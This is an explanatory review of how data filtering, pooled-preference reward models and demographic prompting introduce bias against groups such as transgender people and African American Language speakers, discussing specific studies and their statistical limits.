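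Testing single sentences also differs from real filtering, because the C4 blocklist deletes a whole page if it contains one listed word. If 2% of sentences contained a listed word and these sentences were spread randomly across pages, a 40-sentence page would have a 55% chance of deletion (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). In practice, such words cluster on certain pages, so far fewer pages are deleted, but the sentence-level rate alone doesn't show how many. The researchers tested the guardrails even further from their normal use, giving them web sentences as if a user had typed them, so the results can't show how often a guardrail blocks real conversations about transgender people.

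### Filtering pictures

Developers often use OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each picture fits its alt text, and discard the pairs with low scores. This is a sensible way to remove useless alt text, such as the word "blank". DataComp, a benchmark for dataset building, adopted the method because models trained on the remaining pairs did well on tests such as recognising ImageNet's categories. OpenAI had ruled out any use of CLIP in deployed systems in the model's documentation, but developers trained Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators on data filtered this way.

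Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million image-text pairs, keeping the 30% with the highest scores. Text containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" was less likely to pass than text with other identity terms. Among about 11,000 pictures of a single face, software classified 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. They call this *exclusion amplification*, meaning that a group that starts with fewer pictures also loses a larger share of them. Pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points, but a filter this strict turns a small difference into a much larger imbalance.

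The results for race do not follow this pattern. Pictures that the researchers' method classified as Black passed the filter most often, followed by those classified as Latino, white and Asian. Language made a larger difference, because CLIP had learnt from English text. Pairs with English text made up 36% of the original data and, judging by their pass rate, about 57% of what remained.

The filter may also favour text that fits a stereotype. Text containing "career" or "technology" passed more often when it also mentioned men, and text containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often when it mentioned women. Some of this pattern may be chance, because the researchers picked the words with the largest differences, and the list for men also includes "Texas" and "comfortable".

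These group labels are all guesses based on keywords or faces. A low pass rate may also reflect worse alt text on the websites a group's pictures come from, rather than bias in CLIP. The filter would then be working as intended, but the group would still end up with fewer pictures in the dataset.

### The case for filtering

Unfiltered web data contains material that no developer should use. Hong and colleagues cite an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion pictures that was taken offline in December 2023. They also found many sexually explicit pictures that had passed through DataComp's filters. Developers need better filters for such material.

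Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz criticise filters but acknowledge that they also produce more capable models. A group does not necessarily benefit when developers collect more of its language. Deas and colleagues warn that doing so without speakers' consent could threaten their privacy or spread caricatures. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in WME. Those users may still want a chatbot to understand AAL, which presumably requires AAL in its training data.

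Some developers choose their sources instead of relying on a crawl. *BLOOM* (2022), the report on an open multilingual model, criticises crawling and filtering because the filter's biases are added to those of the web, and because developers lose track of who wrote what. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that the project held events at which language researchers listed websites to include. This brings in human judgement earlier, but the people who choose the websites are still proxies for the people who write them.

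### What removal does to a model

The audits show that several filters remove some groups' language and mentions at higher rates, but not how this changes a model. Dodge and colleagues write that models will perform poorly on text from and about minorities as a "direct consequence" of the removals, but they did not train a model to test this. Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the question to future work.

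Other research makes it plausible that filtering affects the resulting models. Stranisci and colleagues cite one study in which toxicity filtering made models produce less unsafe text but score worse on benchmarks, and another in which removing identity terms could reduce performance for the communities those terms describe. In image data, the proportions of men and women in LAION-400M predicted much of the gender bias in models trained on it. But these studies don't establish how much AAL a model needs in its training data to understand it, or how much later training can compensate for a shortage. Reward models could add further dialect bias.

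It is also unclear how far the audits apply to the leading commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that those for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not describe any filtering for harmful content. Researchers can examine C4 closely only because it is public.

Researchers could also test the blocklist's effects directly, because Dodge and colleagues released C4 both with and without it. They could train the same model on each version, then compare how well the two resulting models interpret AAL and how often they produce abuse or stereotypes. They would have to use equal amounts of text, because the version without the blocklist has 27% more tokens, and a model trained on all of it might do better for that reason alone.

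## What do reward models learn about people from pooled preferences?

A reward model affects which kinds of reply a language model learns to give after pre-training on filtered text. The reward model usually pools all annotators' preferences into one score per reply, which can hide disagreement between annotators.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It converts the scores of two replies, X and Y, into the probability that an annotator prefers X:

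P(X over Y) = exp(r(X)) ÷ (exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y)))

Here r(X) is the reward for reply X, and exp raises the number e (about 2.72) to that power. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of winning. If X leads by one point, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. For a single pair of replies, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds:

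r(X) − r(Y) = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

The formula allows for annotators who sometimes pick the reply they like less, but it assumes they all have the same underlying tastes. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out that people may want different things. For instance, some like detailed replies and others like concise ones, and a model fitted to both groups' choices learns an average that may suit neither. If one group is much larger, the model can end up reflecting only that group's preferences.

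Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer X with a probability of 0.65, and the other 20% prefer it with a probability of only 0.05.

| | Share of annotators | Probability of preferring X | Reward gap (X minus Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 80% | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Smaller group | 20% | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| Pooled choices | 100% | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Weighted average of the two groups' gaps | | | −0.09 |

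The pooled rate of preference for X is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.53, so the reward model learns to score X above Y by 0.12. Separate reward models for the two groups would learn gaps of 0.62 and −2.94. The weighted average of these gaps is −0.09, which favours Y.

A lead of 0.12 predicts a nearly even split between the two replies. But reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whichever reply scores higher, and if nothing restrains it, the tuned model will give X every time, even to the fifth of people who nearly always reject it.

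The figure of −0.09 may not be right either, because it rests on the assumption that groups that choose more consistently also feel more strongly. If a group picks Y 95% of the time, its members may care a great deal, or nearly all of them may have the same slight preference. Their choices would look identical in both cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always work out from comparisons alone which option would benefit people most on average, even with unlimited data.

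Their example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Training on pooled preferences teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This saves most students a few seconds, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford to study. The example shows why a count of preferences can be a poor guide when the stakes differ so much between people.

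Pooling doesn't always favour the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, with enough data on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks replies by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a reply beats each of the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70% and it gets the highest reward, although most annotators prefer A. This is arguably a good compromise, since nobody ranks B last.

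However, A would have won if the developer had left C out of the dataset. So what a reward model learns about people depends partly on which replies they were choosing between. Annotators could also manipulate the result. If the 60% pretended to like C more than B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

### Majority votes

Some developers collect several judgements of each item and keep only the majority's answer, which discards more information than the reward model does. If 1,000 annotators from the example above compared X and Y, X would almost certainly win, and the dataset would record only that X is better. The gap in reward that best fits that label is infinite, not 0.12, and only the limits that developers set on training keep it finite.

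In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that the standard practice is to treat disagreement as noise and remove it, either by majority vote or with statistical models that treat annotators as faulty sensors. Measures of agreement encourage this, because a project can raise its score by dropping annotators who dissent. They argue that in subjective tasks such as rating toxicity, the label that remains usually reflects a Western, white and male perspective.

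Some of the agreement among annotators may not be genuine. According to the review, workers who fear that a client won't pay them may suppress their own views and guess what the client wants. Many teams resist recruiting more varied annotators because they worry that subjective labels will make their results harder to reproduce.

The review describes themes in the literature and does not estimate how many datasets rely on majority votes. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which probably brought in many papers critical of current practice. It almost always treats disagreement as a valuable signal, though some disagreement is not.

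### Inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotations don't record a preference at all. They give examples from two public datasets. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies out of 100, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, also out of 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

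The researchers identified three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and annotators may have seen real differences. In the reactor pair, for example, the first prompt mentions "ignoring alarms", and people rated it 15 points higher on average, a gap that random answers would be unlikely to produce.

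Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much a person's ratings varied within each theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, so a low ratio means the person rated prompts on the same theme similarly. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, dropping the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

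These numbers overstate the effect. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves, so dropping one half moves the overall average by only about 6.6. In the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when all five annotators came from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came from the inconsistent half. The headline figure of 18.6% may combine the two, because 28 flips would be about that share of 150 prompts, while 17 would be that share of only about 91. Some verdicts near the 50-point cut-off would also flip if a random half of the annotators left, so a developer would need to compare the reported flips with that baseline.

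A developer who drops annotators with high ratios to reduce noise may instead remove people who make finer distinctions or who are more permissive, and so treat the stricter view as cleaner data. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about animals, from how vets restrain a frightened cat to how to torture one. Someone who reads each prompt closely might rate them 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100, while someone who reacts only to the topic might rate all five 90. The ratio will tend to make the careful reader look less consistent. This effect might also explain part of the link between consistency and harshness, because people who give every prompt on a dangerous topic the top score show no variation within that topic.

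The paper has some evidence that the filter wouldn't single out demographic groups. Annotators' race, gender, age, politics and several other traits barely predicted their ratios. However, the analysis covered only 97 people. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of being Black, with other traits held equal, runs from about −0.05 to 0.11. The standard deviation between annotators is about 0.09, so a fairly large difference is still possible.

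Repeating items is a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5 to 8% of their items a second time, after a gap. Someone who rates the same greeting 10 and then 100 has contradicted themselves, whatever their values are. But repeats can miss differences in how annotators interpret the question. If one person understands "helpful" as informative and another as comforting, both may still rate consistently.

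Reward models don't reproduce all of their annotators' choices. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a small open reward model trained on 160,800 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset. In 26% of those pairs, it gave a higher score to the reply that the annotator had rejected. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo label each reply as helpful or harmless. These labels supported the annotator's choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model's scores matched that choice both before and after training on this dataset, but in only 34% of the pairs where the scores didn't match it either time.

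Many of the disputed human choices may therefore be mistakes or close calls. But GPT-4 Turbo often rated both replies the same, so a lack of support for the human choice doesn't always mean it rated the other reply higher. Two language models can also share a bias, so their agreement alone isn't a good reason to overrule a person.

### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open reward models on African American Language (AAL) and White Mainstream English (WME). They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They used software with fixed grammar and spelling rules to translate the prompts and replies into AAL. A reward model is accurate on a pair if it scores the better reply higher.

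All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL versions. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In WME, one of the models correctly scored a refusal higher than a reply that supplied a PIN, but in AAL it scored the reply with the PIN higher.

The researchers also compared the models' scores for AAL and WME versions of the same text. The table shows the difference as an effect size, the average gap in scores relative to how much the scores vary. A positive number means the WME versions scored higher on average.

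| Comparison | Type of AAL text | Range of effect sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of a reply | Machine-translated | 0.44 to 1.03 | All 17 models scored WME higher |
| Two versions of a text | Human-written | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 scored WME higher, 9 scored AAL higher, 2 showed no significant difference |
| Two versions of a reply to an AAL prompt | Machine-translated | 0.34 to 0.85 | All 17 models scored WME higher |

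The strong preference for WME thus appears only in machine-translated text. AAL speakers who checked the spelling rules rated the results 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The rules also put AAL spellings into formal chatbot replies, where few people would write that way. The reward models may have given some of the low scores because the text seemed to contain errors.

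The WME text was the original in the machine-translated pairs, but the human-written pairs are mostly tweets by AAL speakers that other people rewrote in WME. A reward model that simply scored original text above translations would score WME much higher in the first set and might score AAL slightly higher in the second. The averages roughly fit this pattern.

But the human-written set is also an imperfect test, because it has no prompts and the reward models had to score tweets as if they were replies. A second analysis of the same set was slightly less favourable to AAL. Nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to text that dialect-detection software rated as more like AAL.

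Mire and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call for human-written prompts and replies in both varieties. Until those exist, the accuracy result is the better evidence of a problem, though it also relies entirely on machine translation. The researchers suggest that accuracy drops partly because preference data contains too little AAL, which would add to its scarcity in training corpora.

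Some AAL speakers prefer WME replies, so higher scores for WME replies to AAL prompts aren't clearly a fault. A speaker who gets worse answers because they wrote in AAL has a stronger complaint. The accuracy test translated both prompts and replies into AAL, but chatbots seldom reply in AAL, so translating only the prompts would come closer to what these users experience.

### Opinions and stereotypes

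*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested whose opinions reward models favour. The study gave seven open models questions from American opinion surveys and had them score each possible answer as if it were a chatbot's reply. It then converted the scores for each question into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

The overall match depended more on the reward model than on the group. In a similar test on PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1 is perfect. But the order of the American groups, from best to worst matched, was fairly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. People from the South and people with less formal education were among the best matched. People with incomes below $30,000 were also better matched than some religious groups and people with more extreme political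 views.

Yang concludes that reward models consistently favour some groups' opinions, but the method could rank some groups above others even if the models scored every answer equally. Suppose a reward model gives two answers the same score, which becomes 50% for each. A group that splits 55 to 45 will match the model at 0.95, and a group that splits 90 to 10 at 0.60, only because the first group is more divided. The groups at the top of Yang's ranking could therefore be those whose members disagree most. Comparing how often each group's most popular answer gets the highest score would help to rule this out.

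The study also used two tests of stereotyping. A typical item in BBQ describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion. The possible answers to the question of who planted the bomb are one man, the other, or unknown. StereoSet offers three continuations of a sentence, one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical and one irrelevant. One item begins with an Arab man from the Middle East, and the stereotypical continuation is that he is probably a terrorist.

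The results varied considerably between models and between tests. On BBQ, two of the seven models tended to score the stereotypical answer highest, and two others mostly favoured "unknown". UltraRM was among the most accurate on BBQ, but on StereoSet it favoured stereotypes about every type of group. LLM-Blender favoured stereotypes about racial groups on StereoSet. Three smaller models showed little preference even between sensible and irrelevant continuations, so their lack of stereotyping may just reflect poor language understanding. All seven did worse on BBQ's questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women and Hispanic people.

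These results show that a reward model can score stereotypes highly, but they do not show that it learnt to do so from pooled human preferences. Every reward model starts as a language model with its own pre-training, and the study did not test the models before they were trained on preferences. StereoSet's labels are also open to Devinney's objections. Most of the data dates from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently. Telling the models which group to answer for had very little effect on how well their scores matched that group's opinions.

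### Dialect prejudice after tuning

Human feedback can reduce one form of prejudice without reducing another. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) distinguishes overt stereotypes, which appear when a prompt mentions race, from covert ones, which appear when it contains only a sample of someone's dialect. The method, matched guise probing, gives a language model texts in AAL or WME and measures which traits or decisions the model associates with the writer. In some tests the two texts had the same meaning, so only the dialect differed.

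The models matched AAL speakers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they also chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAL. Larger models were no less prejudiced in this way, and training on human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. A plausible explanation is that annotators notice an insult to Black people and mark it down, but they can rarely tell from a single reply that the model would have treated a speaker of WME differently. Preference data would then contain many examples of overt prejudice being marked down, but few of covert prejudice.

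Later tests suggest that the problem persists, though their results differ on its form. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American Language (AAL) and versions that crowd workers wrote in White Mainstream English. Three tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each text on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated the AAL versions worse, and the gap grew when the two versions were presented together.

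Naming the dialect made the bias even worse. This appears to contradict the earlier finding that tuning mainly hides overt prejudice, but the two studies used different labels. Hofmann and colleagues identified the speaker as African American, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named only the dialect. Tuning may have trained models to avoid overt prejudice when race is named, but not when only a dialect is. The crowd workers might also have made some tweets more polite as they rewrote them, in which case part of the difference in ratings would not be due to dialect.

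The effect of side-by-side comparison matters for training because language-model judges often compare two replies at once. Kondapally and colleagues tried to correct the bias by tuning a model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but didn't do so consistently when it compared them directly.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured something closer to ordinary text prediction. Given an AAL sentence about refusing to wash the dishes, five of six models assigned a higher probability to the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room". Across the full test, all six favoured standard English. Models that have seen little AAL would be expected to do this, and it needn't involve negative associations with AAL speakers. It could still frustrate someone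 who wants help finishing a message in their own voice.

### Ways to keep the disagreement

The simplest improvement is to train the reward model on percentages instead of majority labels. A figure such as "53% preferred X" shows that the choice was close, which a majority label omits. But it doesn't distinguish a mildly undecided population from one split into two opposed groups.

Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by having the reward model predict a spread of scores for each reply. They tested the method on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The text of the replies explained 53% of the variation in the predicted scores, compared with 89% when the model learnt from helpfulness labels alone and 77% when it learnt from harmlessness labels alone. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning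 that annotators were applying different standards.

Using the spread can also change which reply scores highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried scoring each reply by the low end of its range, which penalises replies that some annotators strongly disliked. The reward model then favoured harmful replies to trick prompts in 13% of cases, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. This rule would probably reject X in the two-group example. It also gives the strongest objectors a lot of power, and the researchers warn that catering to people with extreme preferences can be dangerous.

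*Jury learning* lets developers choose whose judgements count by having a model predict how individual annotators would label a text. In the example, a jury that mirrors the annotators gives X 53% of the votes on average. If both groups have the same number of seats, X gets 35% and loses, even though the annotators' preferences are unchanged. *The Consensus Trap* cites a finding that changing the make-up of the jury altered 14% of toxicity verdicts.

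A simulated jury makes it clear who decided, unlike an ordinary reward model, but it doesn't settle who should decide. The jurors' votes are also predictions. If the original dataset contains only a few annotators from a group, that group's simulated votes may reflect those few people, or a stereotype the model has learnt, more than the group as a whole.

Poddar and colleagues use no demographic categories, so the developer doesn't need to know a user's race, age or gender. The user answers only about two to eight questions, and the reward model uses their choices to infer a set of numbers, z, that summarises their tastes. It then applies the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards that depend on z, so the same reply can score highly for one person and poorly for another.

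One test used two simulated users, one who preferred helpful replies and one who preferred honest ones. The personalised model, built on Llama 2 7B, predicted 76% of their choices correctly, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. The researchers had removed the pairs on which the two users agreed, so a model with a single score for everyone could hardly have done better than chance. With four simulated users and a smaller model, the figures were 61% and 53%. Real people are less predictable than these users, who always followed a fixed rule. If someone's ratings of the same greeting range from 10 to 100, a personalised model may learn tastes that person doesn't have.

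Personalisation also leaves out people who are affected by a reply but never see it. If a user asks for a joke about gay people, a reward model fitted to that user predicts only whether the user will enjoy it. The developer could give gay annotators seats on a jury, but would then have to decide how many, and whether their votes should outweigh the user's.

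## Can a language model speak for a group of people?

A developer who wants gay people's reactions to a joke, but has no gay annotators, can tell a language model to react as a gay person would. This is called *demographic prompting*. Researchers and companies use it to create *AI surrogates*, or "silicon samples", which answer surveys, try out products and write training data in place of people. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes simulated focus groups for election campaigns. The same prompting can make a model label texts on a group's behalf.

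### From a group's name to a stereotype

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that the usual way of training language models makes them poor stand-ins for groups. Web text rarely comes with information about who wrote it. A blind woman who posts a recipe probably doesn't mention her blindness, so nothing in training connects the recipe to blind people. The words "blind person" mostly appear in writing about blindness, whose author is at least as likely to be sighted as blind. A model told to speak as a blind person therefore draws more on text about blind people than on text by them. Wang and colleagues call the result *misportrayal*, because the answer resembles an outsider's idea of the group.

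They also expect *flattening*, meaning less variety within a group than the group really has. Their reason is that training rewards a model for producing the likeliest text, which leaves out less common views. As an account of pre-training, this isn't quite right. The usual training score, cross-entropy, penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the words that actually came next. Suppose 60% of a group answer "yes" to a question and 40% answer "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average penalty is:

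−0.6 ln(q) − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

Suppose 60% of a group gives one answer to a question and 40% gives another. If a model assigns probability q to the majority's answer, its average pre-training loss on these answers is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is 0.67 when q is 0.6, but 1.85 when q is 0.99. Pre-training thus rewards a model for reproducing the split, not for always giving the majority's answer. If models understate the disagreement within groups, later tuning is a more likely cause.

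The last objection is to the prompt itself, because asking for "a Black woman's view" of therapy chatbots assumes that being a Black woman explains the view. Wang and colleagues call this *essentialising*, or treating an identity as a fixed set of traits. This would remain a problem even if the model's answers were varied and realistic.

### Members, outsiders and four models from 2023

To test for misportrayal, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 Americans through Prolific. For each of 16 identities, based on race, gender, age or disability, 100 members answered questions as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, then answered 100 times per identity. All four date from 2023 and are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models perform.

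The researchers used six measures to test whether each of four models gave answers closer to those of group members or outsiders, making 24 comparisons per question. One question was "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?", with the identity changed for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, the same was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people. All six measures use the same answers, so the comparisons are not fully independent. The paper highlights only these five of the 16 identities.

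White people lead the list, which may seem surprising. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race because they see it as the norm, so other people write much of the text that mentions whiteness. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

When asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it might see the issue differently, "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Few people would mention their eyesight when asked about immigration policy. The category also included colour-blind people, who can see such images well enough, so part of the measured gap may arise because the model portrayed someone with less sight than some participants had.

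Chatbots may have written some of the answers attributed to humans. One of the researchers read the answers about life in America for four identities and judged that a chatbot had probably written six of the outsiders' 100 answers about non-binary people and two of the members'. For women, the figures were eight and none. Chatbot answers among the outsiders would make outsiders look more like the models, especially on measures that match each model answer with the closest human one. But for men and Millennials, more of the suspected chatbot answers came from members, and nobody checked the answers about people with impaired vision, so this is unlikely to explain all the results.

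The models did not misportray groups when asked to judge the toxicity of messages or to reword complaints positively. In these tasks, identity made little difference to people's or models' answers. The toxicity task used only three messages, so the result is weak evidence that a model can judge offensive content as a group's members would.

All four models gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. When each set of 100 answers was sorted into five categories, for example by how hard they made life in America sound, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. This comparison is uneven because people categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised the models', but the models' answers also varied less in wording and meaning. For example, the models' non-binary personas often complained that others ignored their pronouns. Among the real participants,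 one used both "he" and "they", and another described misconceptions about who "qualifies" as non-binary.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce these problems:

- **Names in place of labels.** Authors' names appear beside their writing more often than their race does, so the researchers replaced "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre. Answers for Black men and women often moved closer to what members had written, though not in every model. White names helped less, and a name doesn't reveal that someone is blind.
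- **A higher temperature.** Temperature is a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. At 1.4, GPT-4 used as many unusual words as people did, but only because it had started writing nonsense. Its answers still varied less in meaning.
- **Personas without demographics.** Developers sometimes name identities only to collect a wider range of ideas. Personality types, political views or random hobbies produced at least as wide a range in every model, and for one model star signs did well too.

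### Tuning and lost variety

In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) compared ten open models with people on tasks that have no obvious connection to demographic identity. In one task, people chose the colour they most associated with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", from 88 options. They did this twice per word, which let the researchers separate differences between people from each person's inconsistency. In the other task, people compared concepts, for instance by deciding whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers simulated a population from each model by varying the persona or raising the temperature.

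No model matched human variety on the colour task. Versions tuned with human or AI feedback usually varied no more than their untuned counterparts, with some exceptions among Google's Gemma models. The few models that reached the human level on the concept task all lacked this tuning. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning turns small leads in reward into near-certain choices.

Adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt made the answers vary more than adding personas did. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is simulating different people just because its answers differ.

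### Invented people

Some developers ask language models to invent people, complete with life stories and daily routines. In *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026), 126 Americans described themselves, their average day, their values and their hopes. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of people with the same demographic details, producing 1,512 personas.

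The participants, whatever their race, wrote mostly about work, family and everyday life. The models' Hispanic personas tended to use words such as "heritage", "salsa" and "abuela" (grandmother), and their Black personas "resilience", "jazz" and "Atlanta", even when the prompt included the person's occupation, nationality and relationship status. Every prompt stated a race, while the participants were just describing themselves, so the personas would be expected to mention race somewhat more often, but that doesn't explain why these particular details appeared.

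The personas' text was also unusually positive. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, text from Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants. A filter for insults would miss stereotypes like these because they sound like compliments.

When the prompt gave only a race, White personas scored 1.68 for diversity of meaning, while Asian and American Indian personas scored about 1.1. The human groups all scored between 1.86 and 1.97. The published formula can't produce scores this high for groups of this size. The researchers may have doubled the values, which wouldn't change their order. The difference between races is better evidence of flattening than the overall gap between personas and humans, because a prompt with so little detail gives a model little to vary for any group.

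Newer models may be more biased. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined 120,000 personas from 12 models and measured how closely characteristics such as sexual orientation and occupation went together. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were among the least biased, and GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini among the most. Telling the models to avoid bias did not help much.

Developers also build new datasets from existing personas. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes just over a million imaginary buyers, based on four public persona collections. About 53% are female, 44% male and 3% non-binary. The paper calls this split "model-shaped" and says it does not represent any population. Anyone who used the corpus to estimate what non-binary customers want would be studying roughly 30,000 characters that a model invented.

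### Recent models as survey respondents

Pollsters and social scientists can check a model's answers against those of the people it stands in for. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic details of people who had taken the US General Social Survey or the World Values Survey. They compared the models' predictions with those of a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar details. On the American questions, the table predicted 59% of individual answers correctly, and the models predicted between 50% and 59%. On the international questions, the table predicted about 39% correctly, and the models between 17% and 28%.

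The models also greatly exaggerated how much identity matters. Chen and colleagues measured this with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation

Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. A typical marketing task is to find the group that holds an attitude most strongly, and the models would have picked the wrong group in about half of the American cases.

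This problem and flattening can have the same cause, although Chen and colleagues present them as opposites. If 60% of women and 40% of men agree with a statement, gender explains 4% of the variation in answers. If a model always gives each group's majority answer, it removes the variety within each group, and gender then explains 100% of the variation. The annotators in the income example similarly turned a small gap between groups into a complete one.

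The models did much better when Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer. On the American questions, the combined probabilities were very close to the real distribution of opinion. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier research with a similar result. Evidently, a model can give probabilities that reflect the divisions within a group and still fail to reproduce those divisions when it answers as one member at a time.

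In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave two models more information about people, including their personal values. They built a surrogate for each of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey and compared its answers to 15 questions with the participant's own.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the profile, relative to all variation among people | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
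| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Independent patterns in the answers (approximate) | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The surrogates were more typical of their profiles than real people are. Their correlation with the matched individuals was low, but even the estimated typical answer for each profile had a correlation of only 0.44 with what people said. Most of what makes someone's opinions their own isn't in the profile. Running the same prompt again didn't reproduce that individual variation, since repeated answers varied only 12% as much as those of people with the same profile.

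More capable models have not solved the problem. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 47 models answer a Lithuanian workplace survey as 100 real employees. They scored each set of answers from 0 to 1 on how well it reproduced features of the human data, such as the relationships between questions. MiniMax M3 came first among the models with 0.81, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.74 and GPT-6.1 Sol came last with 0.51. A statistical program that generates artificial answers from other employees' responses scored 0.82. The newest model scored clearly below an earlier version in five of ten product lines, and clearly above one in none.

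The ranking is less certain than the scores suggest. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which may have lowered some of their scores. One sample of 100 real employees averaged 0.79 when compared with another, and eight models scored higher, so the test can't distinguish the best models from people. More importantly, employees' details, including age, gender, education and job, improved predictions of their answers by only 1% over predictions based on other employees' answer frequencies, so even a perfect surrogate could learn little from such a profile.

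In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that AI surrogates modelled on individual people estimated American opinion poorly and made more errors for Republicans and Black adults. The surrogates also exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal, according to a companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026).

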